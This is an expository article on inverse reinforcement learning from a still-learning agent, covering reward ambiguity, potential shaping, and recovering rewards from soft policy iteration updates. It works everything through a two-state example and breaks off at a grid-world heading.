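# What a Learner's Successive Policy Updates Reveal About a Fixed Reward

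## The question and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate inverse reinforcement learning to how economists infer preferences from choices, and mention that researchers have used it to study animals.

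Most methods assume that the agent has finished learning and now acts well. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could instead determine the reward while the agent is still learning. Ng and Russell then narrowed the data to "observed, optimal behavior" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and later work mostly kept to agents that act optimally or nearly so. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues returned to Russell's earlier question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2022), where they worded it as determining the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

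An agent that has finished learning no longer does the things it found inferior, so its behaviour reveals little about how inferior they were. Guo and colleagues point out that the time at which a learner gives up an option may reveal this. A diner who drops one restaurant after a single meal and another after twenty has revealed something about both, but someone who starts watching a year later will only see the diner eat at a third restaurant every night.

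The question also matters in practice because people are often still learning what works for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender that treated every choice as a settled preference would infer that the user likes every genre they tried. The researchers expect the problem to become more pressing with personal AI assistants, which will have to infer what people want in tasks those people have not yet mastered.

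### A learner in a small world

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too. Skalse and Abate show that averaging over next states turns such a reward into an r(s,a) with the same consequences, provided the transition probabilities stay fixed. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The *learner* is an agent that changes its policy to earn more of a fixed reward, and each change is a policy update. The *observer* watches the policies change but never sees the reward.

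The return of a run is its discounted total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the learner wants its expected return to be high. Three further quantities describe a policy in more detail. Its Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Its value, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy takes in s. The advantage is the difference between them, or how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

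Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(next state)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A world with two states, A and B, is enough to illustrate the definitions above. The example is not from a published paper, and all its figures follow from those definitions by arithmetic. In either state, the learner can "stay" where it is or "go" to the other state. The discount is 0.5, and the only nonzero reward is r(B,stay) = 1. The best policy goes from A to B and then stays there. Its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from B and half of that, 1, from A.

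Suppose the learner begins by tossing a fair coin in each state. Its values then satisfy V(A) = 0.25·V(A) + 0.25·V(B) and V(B) = 0.5 + 0.25·V(A) + 0.25·V(B), which gives V(A) = 0.25 and V(B) = 0.75. Going in A has an advantage of 0.125 over the coin-tossing average, and staying in B has an advantage of 0.625. A learner that had these numbers would shift towards going in A and, more strongly, towards staying in B.

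### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so the observer can at best narrow the reward down to a set of candidates. Skalse and Abate formalise this by treating what the observer sees as a function f of the reward. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This relation divides all possible rewards into *reward equivalence classes*, each containing all the rewards that would have produced the same observations. Even with unlimited data, the observer learns only which class the true reward belongs to.

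One kind of observation is more informative than another if it splits the rewards into finer classes. Skalse and Abate also prove that anything one can compute from an observation is at least as ambiguous as the observation. The full record of policies includes the finished policy, so an observer who has the record can learn at least as much about the reward as one who saw only the finished policy. The open question is whether the record makes the classes strictly smaller, which depends on which ambiguities it can remove.

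Scale is the most familiar of these. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units but not the ranking of policies. Whether the observer can recover the scale depends on the learner. A learner that always picks the best action acts the same under r and 10r, but one that randomises less as differences in reward grow will act less randomly under 10r.

Adding a constant c to every reward has a similar effect. It raises every policy's return by c/(1−γ) if the process runs forever. If the learner can end a run, however, a positive constant rewards it for continuing, so adding one can change which policy is best. In problems with a single state, this ambiguity is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues try to infer the mean rewards of several options from a learner's choices among them. They must either assume that the observer knows the best option's mean reward or estimate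 only the gaps between it and the others.

Potential shaping is a broader family of changes, and adding a constant is one member of it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way of giving a learner helpful hints without changing what it should finally do. Choose any function g of the state and replace the reward by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s) − γ · E[g(next state)].

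This is the sign convention of Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*; other authors reverse it. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms cancel in pairs:

[g(s₀) − γg(s₁)] + γ[g(s₁) − γg(s₂)] + γ²[g(s₂) − γg(s₃)] + … = g(s₀)

Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the average of g over starting states, and no policy has any influence on where it starts.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also reports in its abstract that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. This exception matters for an observer who knows the environment, because many other changes to the reward can leave the best policy unchanged within a single environment.

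An optimal demonstration leaves parts of the reward undetermined, most clearly the rewards of actions the learner never takes. In the two-state world, lowering r(A,stay) from 0 to −100 does not change the behavior of a learner that already leaves A and stays in B. The most information is lost when there is a single state with several options. Guo and colleagues observe that an optimal demonstration then reveals only that the other options are worse.

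### What shaping leaves behind

The cancelling sum works from any starting state, so shaping adds g(s) to both V(s) and Q(s,a). The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), therefore does not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for every policy in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and also prove the converse. Suppose two rewards give the same advantages under some policy, and let g be the difference between their value functions. Their Q-functions then also differ by g. Since r(s,a) equals Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(next state)], the two rewards differ by g(s) − γ·E[g(next state)], which is potential shaping.

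If a learner's updates depend on its reward only through advantages, a shaped reward produces the same updates as the original at every step, so the observer learns nothing about g by watching longer.

Learners that keep running estimates of Q are a more complicated case because their initial estimates matter. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as a learner with the original reward whose initial Q-values include the potential. An observer who does not know the initial estimates therefore cannot tell whether the potential is in the reward or in those estimates. If the observer does know them, the early updates might in principle reveal something about g.

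In the two-state world the reward consists of four numbers, and shaping can alter them in two independent ways, through g(A) and g(B). Two combinations survive:

u = r(A,go) − 2r(A,stay) + r(B,stay) = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

w = r(B,go) − 2r(B,stay) + r(A,stay) = 0 − 2 + 0 = −2

Shaping adds g(A) − 0.5g(B) to r(A,go), 0.5g(A) to r(A,stay) and 0.5g(B) to r(B,stay). In u these additions sum to g(A) − 0.5g(B) − g(A) + 0.5g(B), which is zero, so shaping leaves u unchanged. The same holds for w with the states exchanged.

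The combination u is what a learner gains by leaving A once and then staying in B for ever, rather than never leaving A. It earns 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 0, so u is 1. The combination w is the change in what a learner earns by leaving B once and settling in A. It earns 0 instead of the 2 it would have earned by staying, so w is −2.

If g(A) = 0 and g(B) = −2, the shaped reward is zero for staying in either state, 1 for leaving A and −2 for leaving B. So u and w can also be read as the rewards for going once shaping has made the reward for staying zero. Econometricians do the same when they fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, as Kang explains. The new reward appears to describe a different preference, since it rewards leaving A and penalizes leaving B, while the original rewarded staying in B. The two rewards compare as follows under the coin-tossing policy.

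| State and action | Original reward | Q | Advantage | Shaped reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| A, go | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| B, go | 0 | 0.125 | −0.625 | −2 | −1.875 | −0.625 |

The other ambiguities each affect u and w differently. Adding a constant changes neither. Changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at −2. Lowering r(A,stay) to −100, which made no difference to the finished behaviour, moves u from 1 to 201 and w from −2 to −102. The record of learning could help with this last ambiguity, since a learner that still sometimes stays in A may react to how bad staying is.

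For many purposes, an observer needs only u and w. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ by shaping and positive scaling, setting aside changes in how a reward depends on the next state that leave its average the same. So anyone who knows u and w up to a common positive factor can rank every policy in the two-state world.

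All of this assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount. The coefficients in u come from the discount. At γ = 0.9, the combination that shaping leaves unchanged would be r(A,go) − 10r(A,stay) + 9r(B,stay), so an observer with the wrong γ would solve for the wrong quantity. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard models of behaviour, even a mild error in the discount or the transitions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

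### What the observer gets to see

At best, the observer sees each policy exactly, as a full table of probabilities. Research on learners often assumes something close to this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), which adopts the "learning from a learner" problem of Jacq and colleagues, gives the observer the parameters of each successive policy and a batch of runs from each. Exact policies are useful for studying what an observer can learn in principle, because anything it can't learn from them it also can't learn from actions alone.

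More often the observer has only actions, sampled from each policy in turn. With unlimited samples, this makes little difference. Skalse and colleagues note that the observer can then recover the policy in every state the learner can reach through actions it sometimes takes, so the main loss is information about rewards in places it never reaches. With limited samples, updates can be too small to detect easily. If one update raises the probability of an action from 50% to 52%, the observer would need about 5,000 visits to that state under each of the two policies for a difference of that size to be two standard errors above zero. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer likewise sees states and actions from the learning period but no policy parameters. It is helped by knowing the learner's step size, which the paper assumes to be small.

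The hardest case is a single stream of actions from one learner that may revise its policy after every step. If it does, the observer sees only one action from each policy and cannot average over repeats. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this case with a stream of states and actions, and Guo and colleagues study it with a single state, which they call the inverse bandit problem. The observer has to make up for the missing repeats with assumptions about how the learner learns.

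## A converged policy: what the end of learning reveals

Watching a learner improve is useful only if it adds to what the finished policy already reveals, which varies widely. A learner may end up always taking the best action in each state, or it may permanently keep some randomness and take worse actions less often. The random policy reveals much more to an observer, because the frequency of the worse actions shows how much worse they are.

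### A learner that ends on the best actions

Suppose the learner settles on a single optimal action in each state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. For every state s and action a,

r(s,a) + γ · E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s),

where V is the value of the observed policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used this condition to characterise every reward for which a given policy is optimal. They worked with rewards R(s) that depend only on the state, so the immediate reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed actions and Pₐ for the matrix under some other action. The value of the policy is then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and the condition becomes

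(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives these inequalities from the equations for Q and V, known as Bellman equations.

The policy is fixed, so its value is linear in the reward. If two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. The zero reward is a solution because every policy earns nothing under it, which makes the observed policy as good as any other. Every constant reward is a solution for the same reason, since all policies earn the same under it.

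In the two-state world, with the rewards for staying shaped to zero, u is the reward for leaving A and w the reward for leaving B. A learner that goes at A and stays at B then has V(A) = u and V(B) = 0. If it stayed in A for one extra step, it would get 0.5u, and this must not exceed u. If it left B and came straight back, it would get w + 0.5u, and this must not exceed zero. So the observer learns only that

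u ≥ 0 and w ≤ −u/2.

The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy both inequalities, but so do 1 and −100. On a plane with axes u and w, the solutions fill a wedge of about 63 degrees. Each of the other three deterministic policies has its own wedge, and the four wedges cover the plane. The finished policy stays the same as the reward moves within a wedge and changes abruptly when the reward crosses an edge. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same point about optimal agents in general, whose choices do not vary smoothly with the reward.

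Skalse and colleagues get slightly more out of an optimal policy by assuming that the learner takes every optimal action with some probability. If staying in A were as good as leaving, such a learner would sometimes stay. Since it never does, the inequalities become strict, which rules out the zero reward but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. Their result can be rewritten as a recipe for producing every reward that fits:

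r(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ · E[Ψ(next state)] − c(s,a).

Here Ψ is any function of the state, and c is zero for the actions the learner takes and any positive number for the others. The shortfall of an action, c(s,a), is what the learner would lose by taking it once and then returning to its policy. In the example, the true shortfalls are 0.5 for staying in A and 1.5 for leaving B, but the observer learns only that both are positive.

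This is enough to reproduce the finished behaviour, but usually not enough to rank other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment, except those with one state and two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks the full set of policies differently. In the two-state world, for example, three rewards in the wedge give different rankings of always staying and always moving, starting from A. Under the true reward, the two policies tie because neither earns anything. With u = 1, always moving is better by 0.67 if w = −1 and worse by 1.33 if w = −4.

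Ng and Russell proposed choosing among the solutions by looking for the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, while limiting the size of the rewards and penalising large ones. Adapted to the example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a mild penalty, this criterion gives 1 for staying in B, −1 for staying in A, −1 for leaving B and 0 for leaving A. Then u = 3 and w = −4, so w/u is −1.33 instead of −2, and always moving from A now looks better than always staying. That preference comes from the criterion, since the learner's behaviour fits every other reward in the wedge equally well.

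### A learner that keeps some randomness

Now suppose the learner also values randomness. At each step it receives its reward plus α times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the learner is certain to take one of them. The weight α is the temperature. Let V(s) be the highest expected return, including these bonuses, that the learner can get from s, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(next state)]. The learner's best policy is then

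π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), with V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

As α approaches zero, this policy approaches one that takes only the best actions.

Econometricians arrive at the same formula without assuming that the agent prefers to act randomly. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the action that is best for it at the time, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the two models give the same choice probabilities for the same reward and discount, so we can't distinguish them from a record of states and actions.

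Cao and colleagues proved which rewards fit a policy of this kind. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount and the temperature, and sees a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. The rewards that lead to π are then exactly

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(next state)],

with one such reward for each function v of the state. Under that reward, v is also the learner's value function.

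One half of the proof rearranges the formula for π. If π is the best policy for some reward r, taking logarithms of that formula gives α ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting r(s,a) + γ · E[V(next state)] for Q(s,a) and solving for r gives the theorem's formula with v = V.

For the other half, pick any v and define r by the formula. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[v(next state)], which equals α ln π(a|s) + v(s). Then

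α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = v(s) + α ln Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation for the value function, and the policy that goes with it is exp((Q − v)/α) = π. It remains to show that the equation has no second solution. Suppose V also solves it, and let d = (V − v)/α. Subtracting the two equations gives

exp(d(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) · exp(γ · E[d(next state)]).

In the state where d is largest, the right-hand side is at most exp(γ · max d). So max d ≤ γ · max d, and since γ is below 1, max d cannot be positive. The same reasoning in the state where d is smallest shows that min d cannot be negative. Therefore d is zero everywhere and V = v.

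If two rewards lead to the same π, subtracting one from the other cancels the term α ln π and leaves g(s) − γ · E[g(next state)], where g is the difference between their value functions. Two rewards therefore have the same converged policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues also explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one value v(s) for each state.

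The formula matches the one for rewards that fit an optimal policy, except that −α ln π(a|s) replaces the shortfall c(s,a). An observer who counts the entropy bonus as part of the learner's objective can infer the size of an action's shortfall if the learner takes that action one time in five, but can infer only that a shortfall exists if the learner never takes it.

In the two-state world with α = 1, solving the two equations for the value function gives V(A) = 1.765 and V(B) = 2.462. The learner converges to a policy that goes from A with probability 0.586 and stays in B with probability 0.794. The last three columns of the table list three rewards that all lead to this policy.

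| State and action | Probability | ln π | Original reward | Reward with staying set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.414 | −0.8824 | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 0.586 | −0.5340 | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay | 0.794 | −0.2308 | 1 | 0 |
| B, go | 0.206 | −1.5792 | 0 | −2 |

Putting the logarithms into the definitions of u and w gives

u = −0.5340 + 2(0.8824) − 0.2308 = 1

w = −1.5792 + 2(0.2308) − 0.8824 = −2

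The observer recovers both numbers exactly, where an optimal policy left a whole wedge.

### What has changed since the theorem

Economists had this result well before 2021. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, wrote that little was known about identifying such models except that it generally fails. Kang credits them with proving that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity about the reward that choices leave, and credits Cao and colleagues with stating the result explicitly for learners with an entropy bonus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) mainly covers how fast estimates improve with more demonstrations, but it also extends the identification results to very general, possibly infinite, sets of states and actions.

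None of this newer work shrinks the equivalence class. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state that entropy regularization gives each reward a unique optimal policy, but that different rewards can still share the same one. They use a least-squares rule to select one reward from the class and study how accurately an observer can estimate it.

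*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the simplest member, ln π, which is the theorem's formula with α = 1 and v = 0. The observer can get a valid reward by estimating the policy and taking its logarithm. But this reward is easy to misread. In the table, ln π is higher for leaving A than for staying there, as if the learner enjoyed leaving, when under the original reward it leaves only to get to B. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods based on maximum entropy tacitly interpret behavior this way, by treating the agent as if it cared only about the immediate reward.

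Misreading ln π as the true reward doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, because the two differ only by shaping. Under ln π, always staying and always moving from A are both worth −1.765, and they also tie under the original reward.

With the 2025 paper's method, the observer can also choose a member of the class by fixing the average reward in each state. If the two rewards in each state must average zero, the resulting rewards equal the advantages that the learner faced when it still chose each action with equal probability: 0.125 for leaving A, 0.625 for staying in B, and the negatives of these for staying in A and leaving B. The observer can therefore work out from the end of learning alone which actions looked better at the start and by how much.

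In practice, this works only if the randomness is large enough to see. At α = 0.1, the learner would leave B on roughly one visit in three million. An observer who knew the exact probability could still recover u and w, but one who saw only a few thousand actions would almost certainly never see the learner leave B.

The observer also has to know that learning has finished. The theorem supplies a reward for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whether or not the learner has converged. For the coin-tossing beginner, the logarithm is the same for every action, so u = w = 0 and the learner appears to have no preference among states or actions. The observer could not detect this mistake from the calculation alone.

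### When the temperature or the discount is unknown

An observer who does not know the temperature α cannot recover the scale of the reward. Doubling both the reward and α doubles every Q and V and leaves the policy unchanged, so strong preferences with much randomness look the same as weak preferences with little. If the true temperature in the example is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the formula returns u = 2 and w = −4. The ratio and the ranking of all policies are still correct. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only error in this model of behaviour that always preserves the ranking.

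An unknown discount is much worse. The theorem holds for every discount from 0 up to but not including 1, and the reward ln π fits the observed policy perfectly at all of them, because setting v = 0 removes the discount from the formula. The policy therefore provides no evidence against any discount, but the other rewards in the class depend on which one the observer assumes.

Suppose the observer of the two-state learner assumes a discount of 0.9 and happens to pick the reward with v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 5. The rewards are then −0.88 for staying in A, −5.03 for leaving it, 0.27 for staying in B and 3.42 for leaving it. A learner with that discount and a temperature of 1 would converge to exactly the observed probabilities. But at the true discount of 0.5, the best policy for this reward is to stay in A and leave B, the reverse of what the real learner should do. Skalse and Abate found that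 a much smaller error in the discount can have the same effect.

More data of the same kind does not help. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities as closely as needed by counting what happens after each action, but cannot estimate the discount this way. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) trace the point in economics to Charles Manski, who observed in 1993 that choices cannot in general identify both the payoffs and the discount unless one assumes a particular form for them. According to Abbring (2020), researchers therefore usually fix the discount in advance. Some instead assume that certain differences between situations do not affect immediate payoffs. Abbring finds that this does not in general single out one discount either, although the observed choices can contradict the assumption. Cao and colleagues show that seeing policies for the same reward under two sufficiently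 different discounts or sets of transitions can determine the reward up to a constant.

### How finished policies compare with other data

Skalse and colleagues order data sources by how finely each divides the possible rewards. The next table applies the part of their ordering that concerns policies to the two-state world, and adds two variants that follow from the results above. It lists the sources from least to most ambiguous.

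| What the observer has | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The Q-function of a known policy | All four rewards |
| A converged soft policy, with α and γ known | u = 1 and w = −2 |
| A converged soft policy, with only γ known | u > 0 and w = −2u |
| An optimal policy that takes every optimal action | u > 0 and w < −u/2 |
| Any one optimal policy | u ≥ 0 and w ≤ −u/2 |
| Runs of an optimal policy that always start in B | w ≤ 0 and w ≤ −u/2 |

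A Q-function determines the reward completely, because the observer can recover the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. At the other end of the table, a learner that starts in B and stays there never shows what it would do in A. Its reward in A could have almost any value, as long as leaving B to collect it would not increase the learner's return. Skalse and colleagues find that runs of an optimal policy are more ambiguous than almost every other source they study. They also point out that almost any source is enough for someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

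Two sources can leave the same ambiguity about the reward, but an observer who mistakes one for the other can still infer the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping is also the only ambiguity for a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) but computes Q as if it would act optimally from then on. With α = 1, such an agent would go from A with probability 0.622 and stay in B with probability 0.818. An observer who used the right model would recover u = 1 and w = −2. One who mistook the agent for a learner with an entropy bonus would get u = 1.27 and w = −2.27. The ratio w/u would then be −1.79, and the observer would wrongly conclude that always moving from A is better than always staying.

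Randomness also helps when the data are comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider two people who judge which of two pieces of behaviour had the higher return. One is always right, and the other makes mistakes, more often when the returns are close. With unlimited answers, the person who makes mistakes reveals more, because the error rate shows how far apart the returns are, whereas perfect answers give only their order. As with the learner's temperature, this works only if the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the difference in return.

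Earlier policies add information to the final policy only if the observer could not have worked them out from it. They may well add information when the learner ends on the best actions, because the final policy does not show how much worse the other actions are. When the learner converges to a soft policy, and the observer knows the temperature and discount, the final policy determines the advantages of every action under every policy. If the observer also knows the starting policy and the update rule, and that rule uses the reward only through advantages, the observer can reconstruct every step of the learning without having watched any of it.

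## A learner that follows soft policy iteration

An observer who has a soft learner's exact policies and knows its temperature and discount can wait for the learner to converge and then recover its reward up to shaping. Watching the learner before it converges could still help the observer recover the reward sooner or discover that one of its assumptions is wrong.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice's grandfather teaches her a board game in Japanese, which Bob does not speak, and Bob watches her improve until she can beat her grandfather. Jacq and colleagues ask whether Bob could work out the rules by watching and then outplay both of them. If he only imitated Alice, he would copy her remaining mistakes, but if he recovered the reward, he could keep improving after she stopped.

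In the formal version, the observer sees a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … and assumes that each earns a higher expected return than the one before. To get a formula for the reward, the observer also assumes that the learner improves in a particular way.

### Greedy and soft updates

The simplest assumption is that the learner is greedy. It computes the Q-function of its current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest Q. In the two-state world, a greedy learner that starts by choosing actions with a coin toss switches to going in A and staying in B. This is the best policy, so the learner never changes it again.

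Even this short record reveals more than the finished policy. Shape the rewards for staying to zero, so that leaving A pays u and leaving B pays w. For a coin-tosser, going from A is then better than staying by 0.75u + 0.25w, and staying in B is better than going by −0.25u − 0.75w. The learner's switch implies that neither number is negative, so w lies between −3u and −u/3. The finished policy adds that w ≤ −u/2, which leaves

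−3u ≤ w ≤ −u/2.

The update narrows the wedge of possible rewards from 63 degrees to 45. It rules out u = 1 and w = −100, which was consistent with the finished policy. A learner that chooses by coin toss leaves B half the time, so if leaving B had a reward of −100, B would have a very low value and the learner would begin by staying in A. It would start going to B only after it had learned to stay there.

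Jacq and colleagues set greedy learners aside because a greedy update usually produces a deterministic policy, whereas real learners keep exploring. They assume soft policy iteration instead, which is the theoretical basis of a well-known learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic. Each update has two steps. The learner first evaluates its current policy π₁, counting the entropy bonus from the next step onwards:

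Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Σ π₁(a′|s′) · (Q(s′,a′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′))],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. It then chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α):

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions. This Q describes how well the learner would do if it carried on with π₁, so it changes from one update to the next. The updates stop when a policy is the soft response to its own Q-function, and that policy is the converged soft policy.

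### Recovering the reward from one update

Taking logarithms of the second step gives

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α ln Z(s).

The observer can compute the left-hand side, α ln π₂. It equals Q + f, where Q is the learner's Q-function and f(s) = −α ln Z(s) depends on the state but not on the action.

Adding a function of the state to Q has the same effect as shaping the reward. To see this, add f(s) to both sides of the evaluation equation. For Q + f to appear inside the expectation as well, the right-hand side must gain γ · E[f(s′)] there and lose it elsewhere. So Q + f satisfies the evaluation equation for the reward

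r̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γ · E[f(s′)],

which is the original reward with potential shaping. The observer does not know f, but now knows the whole Q-function that belongs to r̄, and can solve the evaluation equation for the reward:

r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) − γ · E[Σ π₁(a′|s′) · (α ln π₂(a′|s′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′))].

The sum is −α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₁‖π₂), the average of ln(π₁/π₂) over the actions that π₁ takes. It is zero when the two policies agree in a state and grows as they move apart. This gives the inversion theorem of Jacq and colleagues:

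r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁‖π₂)(s′)].

An observer who knows the temperature, the discount and the transition probabilities can therefore recover the reward up to shaping from two consecutive policies. Once the learner has converged, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to α ln π, the simplest of the rewards that fit a converged policy. Before then, the divergence corrects for the learner choosing π₂ from the values of π₁.

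In the two-state world with α = 1, the coin-tossing learner is equally random in both states, so the entropy bonus raises every Q by the same amount and does not affect the update. In A, going has a Q-value 0.25 higher than staying, and in B, staying has a Q-value 1.25 higher than going. The updated policy therefore goes from A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)) = 0.562 and stays in B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)) = 0.777. The divergence between the two policies is 0.0078 in A and 0.1838 in B, and the formula adds half the next state's divergence to each ln π₂. The next table shows the result and the reward the formula gives for the following update, from π₂ to π₃.

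| State and action | π₂ | ln π₂ | Reward from π₁ and π₂ | Reward from π₂ and π₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.438 | −0.826 | −0.822 | −0.882 |
| A, go | 0.562 | −0.576 | −0.484 | −0.534 |
| B, stay | 0.777 | −0.252 | −0.160 | −0.230 |
| B, go | 0.223 | −1.502 | −1.498 | −1.579 |

From the first pair of policies,

u = −0.484 + 2(0.822) − 0.160 = 1

w = −1.498 + 2(0.160) − 0.822 = −2.

Both are correct after one update. An observer who assumed π₂ was a converged policy would have used ln π₂ alone and got u = 0.82 and w = −1.82.

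### Why later updates add nothing about the reward

The second pair of policies gives four different numbers, but they also yield u = 1 and w = −2, up to rounding. Jacq and colleagues describe the shaping as specific to each update, because f depends on the current Q-function. Even so, an observer cannot narrow down the reward further by combining several updates.

Any reward r can be shaped into r′ = r + g(s) − γ · E[g(s′)]. For every policy, the soft Q-function under r′ is the one under r plus g(s). In the second step of the update, the added g(s) multiplies both Z(s) and every action's exp(Q/α) by exp(g(s)/α). These factors cancel, so both rewards produce the same new policy. Jacq and colleagues prove this for an update from any policy, so it also holds for whole sequences of updates. Two learners with rewards r and r′ that both start at π₁ will both move to π₂, then to π₃, and so on.

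Conversely, any two rewards that take the learner from π₁ to π₂ each differ from r̄ by shaping, so they also differ from each other by shaping. With exact policies and known constants, the first update therefore narrows the reward to a shaping class, and later updates cannot narrow it further. The converged policy narrows it to the same class, by the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

The observer saves time by not having to wait for the learner to converge. Soft policy iteration converges very quickly in the two-state world, where π₃ already matches the converged policy to three decimal places, but it could take much longer in a larger problem. Later updates can also help when the observer has to estimate the policies from sampled actions, the case for which Jacq and colleagues designed their algorithm.

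As with a converged policy, an observer who does not know the temperature cannot determine the scale of the reward. A wrong temperature multiplies the reward inferred from every update by the same factor, so the observer cannot detect the error by comparing updates.

### A second update as a check on the discount

A wrong discount, by contrast, can make the updates inconsistent with a fixed reward. Suppose the observer of the two-state learner assumes a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5. At 0.9, shaping cannot change the combination r(A,go) − 10r(A,stay) + 9r(B,stay). With this discount, the inversion formula gives 7.00 for the combination from the first update and 6.21 from the second. A fixed reward should give the same value both times, so at least one of the observer's assumptions must be wrong.

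The same calculation works for any assumed discount γ, with the combination

r(A,go) − r(A,stay)/(1−γ) + γ · r(B,stay)/(1−γ).

| Assumed discount | From the first update | From the second update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 6.21 |

With h = γ/(1−γ), the first update gives an estimate of 0.25 + 0.75h and the second gives 0.349 + 0.651h. These estimates agree only at h = 1, which corresponds to the true discount, γ = 0.5. So in this example, an observer with three exact policies could work out both the reward and the discount. The converged policy alone would not identify the discount, because it is compatible with every value. The observer can find the discount without knowing the temperature, since a wrong temperature multiplies both estimates by the same factor and they still agree only at γ = 0.5.

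This result comes from one small example, and some learners would provide no check on the discount. If a learner started at its converged policy, its policy would never change, and its behaviour would fit every discount however long the observer watched.

Even in the example, the check depends on seeing the first update. At an assumed discount of 0.9, the second update gives 6.211 and the third gives 6.213, so an observer who missed the first update would have to know the policies very precisely to notice that anything was wrong.

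### The grid-world check

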